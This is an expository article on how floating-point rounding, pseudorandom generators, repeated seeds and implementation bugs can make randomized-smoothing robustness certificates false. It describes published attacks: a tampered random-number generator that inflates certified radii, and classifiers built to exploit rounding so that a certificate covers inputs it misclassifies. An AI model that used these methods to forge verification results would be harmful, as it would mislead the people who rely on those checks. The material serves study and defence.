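# Floating-point and implementation errors that void robustness certificates

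## What a smoothing certificate promises and what the computer calculates

A robustness certificate guarantees that a classifier gives the same answer for a particular input and every other input within a stated distance of it. Certificates are a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier's answer changes. Many defences have withstood the attacks known at the time and then failed against newer ones. If a certificate is true, no attack, known or new, can succeed within the stated distance, because the certificate covers every possible alteration there.

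Randomized smoothing can certify even very large neural networks because it needs only their predictions. Its guarantee rests on a theorem about real numbers and Gaussian noise, but the program that computes the certificates stores rounded numbers, generates noise with a deterministic routine and calls library functions for the statistics. These differences can cause the program to issue a false certificate, which is one whose radius contains an input that the certified classifier labels differently. A procedure is sound if it issues no false certificates, or if its probability of issuing one is no higher than a limit stated in advance.

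### The theorem

Smoothing starts with a base classifier f, which can be any classifier but is usually a neural network. It adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an input x (for an image, every colour value of every pixel) and runs f on the noisy copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give under this noise. The certified radius is a Euclidean (L2) distance from x within which g's answer cannot change. This distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the coordinates. For images with colour values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a radius of 1.0 allows one colour value to change by the full 255 levels, or a hundred colour values to change by 25 levels each.

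Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the result on which most of the field now builds. Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is greater than 1/2. Then g returns A at every input closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64. The theorem has a longer form for many classes, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other class. When p_B = 1 − p_A, this reduces to the shorter form.

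The certificate works because the noisy copies of nearby inputs overlap. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and those of a shifted input x + δ form an identical cloud around x + δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the two clouds occupy much of the same space, so a region that holds 90% of the first must also hold a good share of the second. To put a number on that share, we assume that p is the only known fact about f and find the worst case, which is the region that holds a share p of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second.

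The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard tool of hypothesis testing, gives the answer. Fill the region with the points where the second cloud is thinnest relative to the first. For two Gaussians of equal width that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst region is everything on x's side of a flat wall at right angles to δ. The wall stands Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x. It stands nearer to x + δ, by ‖δ‖/σ, and so f still returns A on copies of the shifted input with probability at least

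Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The guaranteed probability stays above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a shift of length 0.3 lowers it from 0.90 to 0.75, and a shift of length 0.64 lowers it to 0.50, where the guarantee ends.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the resulting bounds depend only on p and the size of the perturbation, whatever the model's architecture. Cohen and colleagues show that the formula for R is also tight, meaning that for any shift longer than R, some base classifier with the same p makes g's prediction change. If f is a two-class linear classifier, R is the exact distance to the decision boundary, so a program given the exact p issues a false certificate if it rounds R up at all.

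The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier may well change its answer very close to x. A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that it bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different class, and that an input an attacker has already altered can also be certified. The paper gives the example of a random classifier that returns one fixed class with probability 0.75 whatever the input. This classifier is useless, but smoothing certifies it everywhere at a radius of 0.67σ. The distance is measured in the space where the program adds the noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) applies this to sound recordings, where a radius for noise added to the waveform and a radius for noise added to features extracted from it are different guarantees,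 even if the feature radius is the larger number.

### The procedure

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, because that would require running f on every possible noisy copy, so the program estimates p by sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* gives pseudocode for what has become the standard procedure, which has four steps.

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies of x (100 in the original experiments), run f on each and pick the class with the most votes.
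2. Draw a large number n of fresh noisy copies (100,000), run f on each and count the votes for the picked class.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound, a number that exceeds the true p with chance at most α (0.001). The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound for a binomial proportion.
4. If the bound is greater than 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

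Step 2 draws a fresh sample because a class that wins a small vote has often won partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would push the estimate of p upward. If step 1 picks a class that is not the most probable one, that class has p of at most 1/2. The bound then exceeds 1/2 with probability at most α, so the procedure nearly always abstains. With probability at least 1 − α over the random draws, the whole procedure either abstains or returns a class and radius that are correct for g.

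Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 110 seconds on the larger images of ImageNet. At that rate, the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) cites this figure as a reason to look for substitutes that need less computation. A version of the code that Microsoft distributes is only 117 lines of Python and imports its Gaussian functions from the library SciPy and its binomial confidence bound from the library statsmodels. The two-sample scheme is still in use. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) certifies images with 100 votes for selection and 10,000 for estimation.

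The best possible outcome shows how the numbers behave. Suppose all 100,000 votes go to the picked class. That does not prove p = 1, because a class with p slightly below 1 could also win every vote. The chance of a clean sweep is pⁿ, and the lower bound is the value of p at which that chance equals α:

p = 0.001^(1/100000) ≈ 0.99993.

Φ⁻¹ of this number is about 3.81, so the radius is 3.81σ. This is the largest radius any input can get with this sample size and α, even if f returns the same class everywhere and g is therefore robust at any distance. If f returns a different class for just one sample, the radius falls to about 3.74σ. The maximum radius grows very slowly with the number of samples. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a 4σ radius requires roughly 10⁵ samples; solving the formula exactly gives about 218,000.

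### Rounded numbers

The theorem treats x, the noise, p and R as real numbers, but a computer stores almost all of them as floating-point numbers. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a significand, which is a fixed-length string of binary digits. Its value is ±1.d₁d₂…d_m × 2^e, where the exponent e sets the position of the binary point, much as in scientific notation. The representable numbers are evenly spaced between consecutive powers of two, and the spacing doubles at each power of two.

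| Format | Bits for sign, exponent, significand | Spacing just above 1 | Spacing from 128 to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision (16 bits) | 1, 5, 10 | 0.00098 | 0.125 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 1, 8, 23 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 1, 11, 52 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Neural networks mostly run in single precision or lower. Half precision is coarse enough to matter for images, because for pixel values between 0.5 and 1, only about eight half-precision numbers fit into the step from one 8-bit brightness level to the next.

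When the result of an operation falls between two representable numbers, the computer by default rounds to the nearer one, or in a tie to the one whose last binary digit is 0. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) illustrates this with a toy eight-bit format that uses four bits for the significand. In that format, 6.5 is 1.1010 × 2² and 4.75 is 1.0011 × 2². Their exact sum is 11.25, or 1.01101 × 2³, which has one digit too many. It lies halfway between 11 and 11.5, so the computer rounds it to 11, whose last binary digit is 0. Since 6.5 + 4.5 is exactly 11, adding noise of either 4.75 or 4.5 to an input of 6.5 produces the same noisy input.

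The same thing happens in single precision, but in less significant digits. When a noise value of about 0.001 is added to a pixel of 210/255, or about 0.82, the spacing between representable numbers is 2⁹ times finer near the noise value than near the sum, so about 500 neighbouring noise values give the same result.

An error in the eighth decimal place is harmless in most calculations, but it can invalidate a smoothing certificate because the smoothing theorem allows any base classifier, including one that reacts to the last binary digit of its input. Voráček and Hein have built such classifiers and obtained false certificates from them.

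### What the proof needs from the program

Each step of the procedure relies on something that the proof takes for granted.

1. *True Gaussian noise.* Every coordinate of every noisy copy must be an independent draw from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A program starts from a pseudorandom number generator, whose output is deterministic, and converts uniform integers into approximately Gaussian values with floating-point formulas.
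2. *Exact addition.* The base classifier must receive x plus the noise. In practice it receives the rounded sum.
3. *Independent votes from one fixed classifier.* The theorem permits f to be random, but an answer may not depend on earlier calls. Voráček and Hein give the plainest violation: a function that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 from then on. Any processing between the noise and the final class also counts as part of f, and it has to be the processing that the deployed system uses. *TorchLean* (2026), which describes a framework for verifying neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, makes the related observation that a certificate computed with the wrong padding or the wrong batch axis is still a certificate, for a computation that nobody intended.
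4. *A valid bound.* The number from step 3 of the procedure may exceed the true p with chance at most α. That takes fresh votes, a sample size fixed in advance, and a library routine that does not itself return a value slightly too high.
5. *An exact radius and an exact norm.* The program must not overstate σΦ⁻¹(p), and whoever checks a perturbation against the radius must not understate its length. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, accordingly distinguish the ideal radius R from the radius R̃ that an implementation computes, and note that the norm of a perturbation goes through the same rounding.

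If the radius is wrong only in its last digit, the certificate can be wrong only about inputs at the very edge of the ball. But errors in generating the noise or adding it to the input can make the radius wrong by any amount, because the votes may no longer show how the classifier behaves under the noise the certificate assumes.

### Sampling error, mistakes and rounding

The guarantee allows some false certificates. With α = 0.001, a run over 10,000 test images may on average overstate p for up to ten of them. Lowering α reduces this number and shrinks the radius only slightly. For a unanimous vote of 100,000 samples, cutting α to one in a million lowers the radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. A single input that breaks a certificate therefore does not by itself show that the program is at fault, because it may be one of the failures that α allows.

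Those terms don't cover programming and reasoning mistakes, which can be large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes a case from a different family of certifiers, which bound how fast a network's output can change. When Tobler and colleagues formally verified such a certifier, they found exploitable flaws in the reference code of the original method, GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust at a distance of 1.58 on 98.42% of the MNIST test images of handwritten digits. Attacks within that distance succeeded on an even larger share.

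Khilji and colleagues found a mathematical error in AuditVotes, a published smoothing method with released code. The method discards the noisy copies on which the network is not confident and counts votes among the rest. If it discards nine copies in ten and one class takes nine tenths of the remainder, the code uses a probability of 0.9. The theorem needs the share of all noisy copies that are kept and vote for that class, which is 0.09. Khilji and colleagues picked 128 test images without looking at the model's output, and the released calculation gave 107 of them a positive radius. They attacked those 107 and confirmed for twelve of them, with 250,000 fresh samples at both the original and the perturbed image, that the filtered classifier's label changes within the kind of radius that the method reports. When they calculated the share out of all copies, the median radius on CIFAR-10 fell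 from 0.67 to 0.33. The error is in the method's published proof as well as its code, so better arithmetic would not have caught it.

Rounding errors are harder to see because they can occur even when the code matches the pseudocode line for line and every formula is right. Taking more samples does not help if rounding has shifted the distribution of the votes, because a larger sample only estimates the wrong probability more precisely. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) distinguishes rounding in the network's execution from rounding in the certifier's own computation, and a certifier can account for one and ignore the other. Smoothing adds a third source, the generation of the noisy copies. Few implementations account for all three. Khilji and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence statements hold in real arithmetic, while their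 program evaluates them with SciPy's ordinary functions. They have kept the vote counts so that someone can later redo this last step with validated functions.

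## Generating the random noise

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about 307 million Gaussian values, because each copy needs one for each of the image's 3,072 colour values. An ImageNet image at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values and needs about 15 billion. The pseudorandom number generator produces integers that look uniformly random, and a second routine, the sampler, turns them into Gaussian values. If either stage goes wrong, the program still prints a class and a radius that look normal.

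### Generators and seeds

A generator keeps an internal state. Each call updates the state by a fixed rule and calculates an output from it. The starting state comes from a number called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence of outputs.

PCG64, the default in the numerical library NumPy, has a 128-bit state. At each call it multiplies the state by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 128 bits. It then combines the two halves of the state and rotates the bits to give a 64-bit output. Philox, which the machine learning library PyTorch uses on graphics processors, instead runs a counter (0, 1, 2 and so on) through a deliberately weakened cipher, so each parallel unit can calculate its own part of the sequence. On CPUs, PyTorch uses an older generator, the Mersenne Twister MT19937.

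The defaults below for NumPy come from its documentation page *Random Generator*, and those for the other libraries come from the survey in *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026).

| Library | Default generator | Seed if the user gives none |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy | PCG64 | Fresh randomness from the operating system |
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | MT19937 | Operating system (system time on 32-bit Windows) |
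| PyTorch, graphics processor | Philox | Operating system |
| TensorFlow | Philox | Operating system |
| JAX | ThreeFry | None; the user must supply one |
| Keras | That of the underlying library | The fixed text "global_seed" |

The integers themselves are good enough for most purposes. BigCrush, a battery of 106 demanding statistical tests, calculates about 160 statistics and flags the most extreme 0.2% of values of each, so even a perfect generator would fail at least one test in about 27% of runs. Antunes (2025), in *Statistical Quality and Reproducibility of Pseudorandom Number Generators in Machine Learning technologies*, ran BigCrush on 896 sequences from each of several generators. About 30% of the PCG and Philox sequences failed at least one test, although the designers of both advertise that they pass. Wartel and Hill (2026), in *Assessing the Stochastic Properties of Modern Pseudo-Random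 Generators for Parallel Computing*, found the same pattern in a larger test, where 69.8% of 2,002 Philox sequences passed every test.

When Antunes counted only test failures far too extreme to be due to chance, NumPy's PCG and Philox had none. PyTorch's MT19937 had about two per sequence, nearly all in tests for linear relations among the output bits. An ordinary image classifier's votes are unlikely to depend on those relations.

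### Repeated seeds

A much larger error can come from one misplaced line of code. A graphics processor cannot hold 100,000 noisy copies of an image at once, so the program runs them in batches. Suppose it runs 100 batches of 1,000, and the programmer sets the random seed inside the loop. Every batch then contains the same 1,000 noisy copies, so 99,000 of the 100,000 votes the program counts are repeats.

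If all 1,000 distinct votes agree, they support a lower confidence bound of 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.9931 and a radius of 2.46σ. The program puts n = 100,000 into the formula, gets 0.99993 and reports 3.81σ, which is 55% too large. A class whose true probability is just under 0.99993 wins 1,000 independent votes unanimously 93% of the time, so the program overstates that class's radius with probability 0.93, although the certificate's failure probability is supposed to be at most 0.001. The program also overstates the radius when the vote is not unanimous. If 990 of the 1,000 distinct votes go to one class, they support a radius of about 1.98σ, but the program reports about 2.29σ.

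If several processes share the work and start from the same seed, they all draw the same noise. A program that resets the seed between selecting the class and estimating its probability can reuse the selection noise in the estimate, but the proof requires fresh samples. In JAX, passing the same seed to every batch gives each batch the same noise.

Fixed seeds are still worth using because they let other people reproduce a result. The program should set the seed once and let the generator run through all the batches. If it uses several processes, each needs its own stream, and the `spawn` method of NumPy's generators creates independent child generators. Using the same noise for different images does less harm, because each certificate keeps its own failure probability, but the failures may then come in clusters.

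### From integers to Gaussian values

NumPy's sampler uses the Ziggurat method, which divides the area under the bell curve into pieces of equal area. Eight bits of a random integer select a piece, one bit sets the sign, and the other 55 set the position within the piece. Most draws are then complete, but the rest need an extra check, and a separate routine handles the far tail.

The Box–Muller method takes two numbers, u₁ and u₂, spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and calculates two Gaussian values:

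z₁ = √(−2 ln u₁) · cos(2πu₂)

z₂ = √(−2 ln u₁) · sin(2πu₂).

A point whose coordinates are two independent standard Gaussian values lies further than r from the origin with probability e^(−r²/2), and every direction is equally likely. The square root gives the point's distance from the origin, and u₂ gives its direction. According to an answer in the PyTorch Forums thread *How does torch.randn generate variates?*, PyTorch appears to use Box–Muller on both kinds of processor, and only the source code documents this.

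Box–Muller has a built-in limit. A program that makes u₁ by dividing a 32-bit integer by 2³² cannot produce a positive number smaller than 2⁻³², and it has to exclude zero because the logarithm would be infinite. No noise value can therefore be further from zero than

√(−2 ln 2⁻³²) ≈ 6.66

standard deviations. A true Gaussian has no such limit, so the sampled noise lacks part of the tail that the theorem assumes.

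A true Gaussian pair lies beyond this distance with probability exactly 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion. A noisy CIFAR-10 image uses 1,536 pairs, so at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ of all true noisy copies contain a pair that the program cannot generate. For an ImageNet image, which uses 75,264 pairs, the share is at most 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. In the worst case, the classifier would have assigned all the missing copies to another class. The class probability under true Gaussian noise is then lower than under the program's noise by at most that share, so subtracting the share from the lower confidence bound removes the error.

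The table applies this correction to a unanimous vote of 100,000, which would otherwise give 3.81σ. It includes uniform numbers with 24 random bits, which match the precision of a single-precision significand (counting its leading 1), and uniform numbers with 53 random bits, which match the precision of a double.

| Random bits in u₁ | Largest noise value | Missing copies, CIFAR-10 | Missing copies, ImageNet | Corrected radius, CIFAR-10 | Corrected radius, ImageNet |
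|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.77σ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 3.60σ | 2.61σ |
| 32 | 6.66σ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.81σ | 3.76σ |
| 53 | 8.57σ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.4 × 10⁻¹² | 3.81σ | 3.81σ |

The truncation hardly matters with 32 bits, but with 24 bits and a large image it reduces the radius by almost a third in the worst case. The real loss is probably close to zero, since there is no obvious reason for an ordinary network's answer to change on exactly the missing copies, but a certificate is supposed to hold without such assumptions.

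A Python routine on Hugging Face that reproduces PyTorch's noise on GPUs adds half a step to u₁, which moves the limit to 6.76σ and halves the missing share per pair. It also keeps only one value from each pair, so it needs twice as many pairs. These two differences cancel, so the bounds for 32 bits stay the same.

This calculation also covers only truncation. A 32-bit u₁ leaves gaps in the tail, where the largest possible distance from the centre is 6.66 and the next largest is 6.56. In principle, a base classifier could recognise the values that the sampler can produce and treat them differently from all others. Voráček and Hein's own false certificates come from rounding when the noise is added to the input, but they also call the distribution that programs actually sample from "uncontrolled" and argue that a certificate should not rely on it. Exact sampling from a table of integer probabilities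 avoids this problem.

Samplers can also be broken. In Habana's *Strange results with torch.randn*, a thread on the support forum for Gaudi accelerator chips, a user reports that an image generator produced very different pictures on a Gaudi chip than on other processors. When the user generated the starting noise on an ordinary processor instead, the pictures became comparable. The company acknowledged the issue and suggested using a hand-written Box–Muller routine until it had a fix. Bad noise would be harder to notice in a certificate, where it only changes a number, than it was in the user's pictures.

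### When an attacker supplies the randomness

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied how an attacker could manipulate a smoothing certificate by controlling only the random numbers. In their threat model, the victim's network, images and certification code are genuine, but the attacker has altered the random number generator or runs the hardware or cloud service that supplies the noise. An attacker who inflates the certified radius makes the victim trust a prediction that a small change could overturn, while one who reduces it makes the victim abstain or spend time on more samples. This is a strong assumption, but it has a precedent in Dual EC DRBG, a backdoored cryptographic random number generator that the US National Security Agency promoted as a standard.

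They certified 500 CIFAR-10 test images with ResNet-110, a 110-layer image classifier trained on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25. Each certificate used 100 votes for selection and 10,000 for estimation, with α = 0.001. With correctly generated noise, the smoothed classifier classified 374 images correctly and 80 incorrectly, and abstained on 46.

The simplest version of the attack replaces the Gaussian noise with another distribution while the program goes on calculating radii as if nothing had happened. Dahiya and colleagues tried four:

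- Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.
- Half-normal noise, which is Gaussian noise without its minus signs.
- Uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25.
- Bernoulli noise, which is either 0 or 1.

These swaps change the spread of the noise as well as its shape. The uniform noise has a standard deviation of only 0.14. The half-normal noise has a standard deviation of only 0.15, and it brightens every colour value by 0.20 on average. If the noisy copies differ less from one another, the network will tend to give them the same class, and the program will wrongly count that agreement as evidence of robustness.

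A more covert version alters PCG64 inside NumPy, so the fault enters before the sampler runs. It comes in three forms, each with four strengths. The skewness attack makes negative noise values positive, changing all of them at the strongest setting and every fifth one at the mildest. The positive-kurtosis attack pulls some values towards zero, and the negative-kurtosis attack leaves fewer values near zero. The percentages in the table refer to images that received the same class with both unaltered and altered noise.

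| Noise | Radius 1.5 to 2 times too large | More than 2 times | Largest ratio | Still correct, of 374 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 2% | 7% | 6.0 | 282 |
| Half-normal | 10% | 18% | 76 | 287 |
| Uniform | 7% | 28% | 14 | 128 |
| Bernoulli | 3% | 4% | 9.6 | 154 |
| Skewness, strongest | 10% | 18% | 81 | 287 |
| Skewness, mildest | 4% | 5% | 18 | 363 |
| Positive kurtosis, strongest | 10% | 16% | 41 | 349 |
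| Positive kurtosis, mildest | 3% | 4% | 6.1 | 369 |
| Negative kurtosis, strongest | 2% | 2% | 2.1 | 361 |

Uniform noise inflates the most radii, but it also removes most of the correct answers, which the victim would notice. The strongest positive-kurtosis attack looks more dangerous because it inflates a quarter of the radii by at least half and preserves 349 of the 374 correct answers.

The percentages are a better guide to the threat than the paper's headline factor of 81, which is less alarming in absolute terms. With 10,000 votes, even a unanimous result gives a radius of 3.20σ, or 0.80. A radius that grew 81-fold must therefore have started below 0.01, which is a change of about two and a half brightness levels in a single colour value. Ratios are also unstable when the starting radius is so close to zero. The strongest skewness attack produces exactly the half-normal distribution,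 yet the two runs have maximum ratios of 81 and 76.

Dahiya and colleagues measured how much the radii grew but did not search for adversarial examples within the larger radii. They argue that such examples are likely by citing Cohen and colleagues, who attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers beyond their correctly computed radii and succeeded with probability 0.17 at 1.5 times the radius and 0.53 at twice the radius. These results make false certificates very plausible here, but they come from a different dataset.

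### What the randomness tests caught

The US standards agency NIST publishes a suite of 15 tests for random bits. Dahiya and colleagues ran it on 1,000 sequences of a million bits from each generator. NIST expects a good generator to pass each test at least 980 times. Three of the tests, including the frequency test, which compares the numbers of zeros and ones, detected every altered generator. For the mildest skewness and positive-kurtosis attacks, however, pass rates dropped clearly only on sequences longer than 100,000 bits. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for these three tests, so a user who follows the guidance can easily miss these attacks.

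Skewness attacks are easier to detect in longer bit sequences. A million bits make 15,625 integers of 64 bits, each with one sign bit. The mildest attack lowers the share of negative signs from 50% to 40%, which changes about 1,560 bits. The number of ones in a million fair bits typically varies by 500, so the attack usually stands out. In 100,000 bits, the attack changes about 156 bits and the typical variation is 158, so random variation in the other 63 bits of each integer hides it.

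Testing the finished Gaussian values works better against these two attacks. The Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for normality, rejected every skewness setting on 5,000 values. It also rejected every positive-kurtosis setting except the mildest, whose p-value of 0.045 was above the 0.01 threshold. Dahiya and colleagues then ran six normality tests 1,000 times each on samples of different sizes. The altered generators did not all conclusively fail all six tests until the samples reached 100,000 values, and at that size unaltered PCG64 also failed one test.

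Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies takes about 31 million noise values. Even the mildest skewness attack shifts their mean by 0.16σ, hundreds of times more than chance would. Averaging the values would therefore reveal the attack, but an attacker who expected this check could alter the noise in a way that keeps its mean at zero.

The NIST results for the unaltered MT19937 look wrong. It failed nearly all the tests on all 1,000 sequences, including the frequency test, but Antunes found that it consistently fails only one or two of BigCrush's much harder tests. The most likely explanation is a formatting error. MT19937 produces 32-bit integers, and if the test program wrote them as 64-bit integers, half of the bits would always have been zero.

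### What a cryptographic generator guarantees

A cryptographically secure generator meets a stricter standard. If its seed is secret and random, no algorithm that runs in a practical amount of time can tell its output from true randomness. In smoothing, running a neural network and counting its votes is itself a practical algorithm. If the votes differed noticeably between this generator and true randomness, they could be used to tell the two apart. Votes made with a secure generator are therefore as trustworthy as votes made with truly random integers, for any base classifier that is practical to run.

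PCG64, Philox and MT19937 have no such guarantee. Dahiya and colleagues describe PCG64 as a NIST-certified secure generator, but Prabhu and colleagues point out that none of NumPy's algorithms is cryptographically secure, even though NumPy takes its default seeds from a secure source. Passing the test suite does not prove that a generator is secure, and NIST itself advises against certifying generators based on these tests.

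Even a secure generator protects only the integers it produces. Box–Muller still cuts off the tail, a misplaced seed still repeats the batches, and an attacker can still alter the noise after it leaves the sampler. Dahiya and colleagues similarly argue that converting the output into a Gaussian gives attackers a new place to interfere. It also matters who chooses the seed and when, because someone who is allowed to try 1,000 seeds and publish the best certificate can end up with an overstated probability up to 63% of the time at α = 0.001, whichever generator they use.

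Machine learning also has few secure generators. PyTorch supports only one, torchcsprng, which was last updated in 2021 and needs extra work to run with current versions of PyTorch. Prabhu and colleagues found no machine learning framework that runs its generators through a full battery of statistical tests. Their 2026 catalogue of attacks on randomness still uses Dahiya and colleagues' work as its example for smoothing.

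Prabhu and colleagues' defence, RNGGuard, replaces PyTorch's random functions while a program runs. Its basic mode makes sure that generators get seeds from the operating system, and switches to a secure generator only for privacy applications. One round of ordinary training took 22 seconds in this mode and 15 seconds without RNGGuard. The same round took 132 seconds in a second mode, which tests the random values as the program draws them. This mode tests 100 values at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. At RNGGuard's threshold, a sample of 100 triggers a warning only if the gap is at least about 0.16. The mildest skewness attack creates a true gap of 0.10, so most of these tests would miss it.

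## False certificates from adding noise in floating point

Even with perfect Gaussian values, adding the noise to the image can lead to false certificates, because the computer rounds each sum. For any input, there are representable numbers that this addition cannot produce, whatever the noise. A base classifier that looks for such numbers can recognise the noisy copies of one particular image. The false certificates of Voráček and Hein come from classifiers that do this.

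### Sums that never occur

In the toy eight-bit format, neighbouring numbers are 0.25 apart between 4 and 8, and 0.125 apart between 2 and 4. As a result, adding noise to an input of 6.5 can never give 2.125. The noise would have to be −4.375, which the format can't represent, and the two nearest values it can represent, −4.5 and −4.25, give 2 and 2.25. An input of 2 can give 2.125, with noise of 0.125. So a classifier that receives 2.125 can rule out 6.5 as the input.

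The gaps get worse nearer to zero. The format has 16 numbers from 1 up to but not including 2, but adding noise to 6.5 can produce only four of them: 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75.

Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues proved a general rule of this kind in *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022), while studying noise in private statistics. For any nonzero x, the floating-point sum of x and any other number is a multiple of half the spacing at x. The proof for positive x uses the largest power of two that does not exceed x (4 when x is 6.5).

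- If the noise lies below minus half that power, its own spacing is at least half the spacing at x. Both terms are then multiples of the half-spacing, and so is their sum.
- Otherwise the sum is at least half that power, and every representable number of that size is a multiple of the half-spacing.

The rule identifies only some of the unreachable values. It excludes 1.0625 as a noisy version of 6.5 but not 2.125, which is unreachable because the required noise falls between two representable values.

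Zero is an exception, because adding noise to 0 returns the noise with all its digits intact. In double precision, every noisy version of 1 is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³. Many noisy versions of 0 have digits beyond the 53rd binary place, and a value with such digits cannot have come from 1.

### A false certificate in one dimension

Voráček and Hein's simplest classifier takes a single number x and stores one number, a = 210/255 (about 0.82). It calculates (x − a) + a and returns class 1 if the result equals x and class 0 otherwise. In real arithmetic the two are always equal, so the classifier would always return class 1. In floating point, it approximately tests whether x could be a noisy version of a.

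The toy format shows how the test works when the stored number is 6.5. Adding noise of 4.75 to 6.5 gives 11 after rounding. Subtracting 6.5 from 11 gives 4.5 rather than the original noise, but adding 6.5 again still gives 11, so the classifier returns class 1. For the value 2.125, subtracting 6.5 gives −4.375, which rounds to −4.5. Adding 6.5 again gives 2 instead of 2.125, so the classifier returns class 0.

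John Reiser and Donald Knuth showed in 1975 that, with very rare exceptions, the subtraction recovers either the original noise or another value that gives the same sum. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022), an earlier workshop version of Voráček and Hein's paper, puts the exceptions at roughly one in 10⁸ random trials.

The whole experiment takes only a few lines of Python, in double precision:

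1. Set σ = 0.5, the number of samples to 100,000 and α = 0.001.
2. Define the classifier as the test of whether (x − 210/255) + 210/255 equals x.
3. Draw 100,000 Gaussian noise values.
4. Add them to the input 0 and run the classifier. Class 1 gets a share of 0.46.
5. Add the same values to the input 210/255 and run the classifier. Class 1 gets a share of 1.0.
6. Subtract √(ln(1/α)/2n), which is 0.0059, from the second share to get a lower confidence bound of 0.994.
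7. Calculate the radius, 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.994) = 1.26.

Step 6 uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler and looser than the Clopper-Pearson bound. Clopper-Pearson gives a radius of 1.9. Either radius covers every brightness from 0 to 1, so the certificate guarantees class 1 for all of them. But the smoothed classifier returns class 0 for the input 0, which is 0.82 away from the certified input. Sampling error cannot explain the contradiction, because with 100,000 votes a share of 0.46 is about 25 standard errors below one half.

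The figure of 0.46 follows from the spacing of double-precision numbers. This table shows the calculation for the input 0, whose noisy copies are the noise values themselves.

| Noisy copy of 0 | Share of all copies | Proportion that pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.32 | 26% | Practically all |
| 0 to 0.32 | 24% | 23% |
| −0.18 to 0 | 14% | 13% |
| −1 to −0.18 | 34% | 33% |
| Below −1 | 2% | 80% |

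Copies above 0.32 pass because the subtraction and the addition are both exact. Copies close to zero usually fail because subtracting 0.82 rounds off their lowest digits.

The certificate can be false even when the vote is not unanimous. Voráček and Hein also certified the input 200/255 with the same classifier, whose stored number is still 210/255. By the same kind of calculation, about 96% of the noisy copies of this input pass. That supports a radius of about 0.87 even with Hoeffding's bound, which is large enough to include the input 0, 0.78 away.

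### From one number to a whole test set

The same test works on images. If the classifier applies it to only one colour value, the program certifies every image with brightness level 210 at that position, with a radius of 1.26. Changing that value to 0 flips the answer.

A stricter classifier stores a complete image and returns class 1 only if each of the input's 3,072 colour values passes the test against the corresponding stored value. Noisy copies of the stored image practically always pass. With σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, the certified radius is 3.81, the largest that this number of samples allows.

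Voráček and Hein tried this on every image in the CIFAR-10 test set. They raised 512 randomly chosen colour values of each image by one brightness level, which moves the image by √512/255, or just under 0.09. At most 20% of the noisy copies of the altered image then passed, so the smoothed classifier's prediction changed at about one fortieth of the certified radius. Each altered value needs to fail the test only about 0.3% of the time for the pass rate over all 512 to fall to about 20%.

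The next classifier stores a set of images and checks whether the noisy input fits any of them. According to Voráček and Hein, a standard network architecture with only linear layers and ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) can implement it.

Their largest construction gives correct answers as well as large radii. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two and took 500 test images from each. The base classifier stores all 1,000 images and follows three rules:

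- If the noisy image fits a stored image of class 1, return class 1.
- If it fits only a stored image of class 0, return class 0.
- If it fits neither, return class 1 when the first colour value is above 127/255, and class 0 otherwise.

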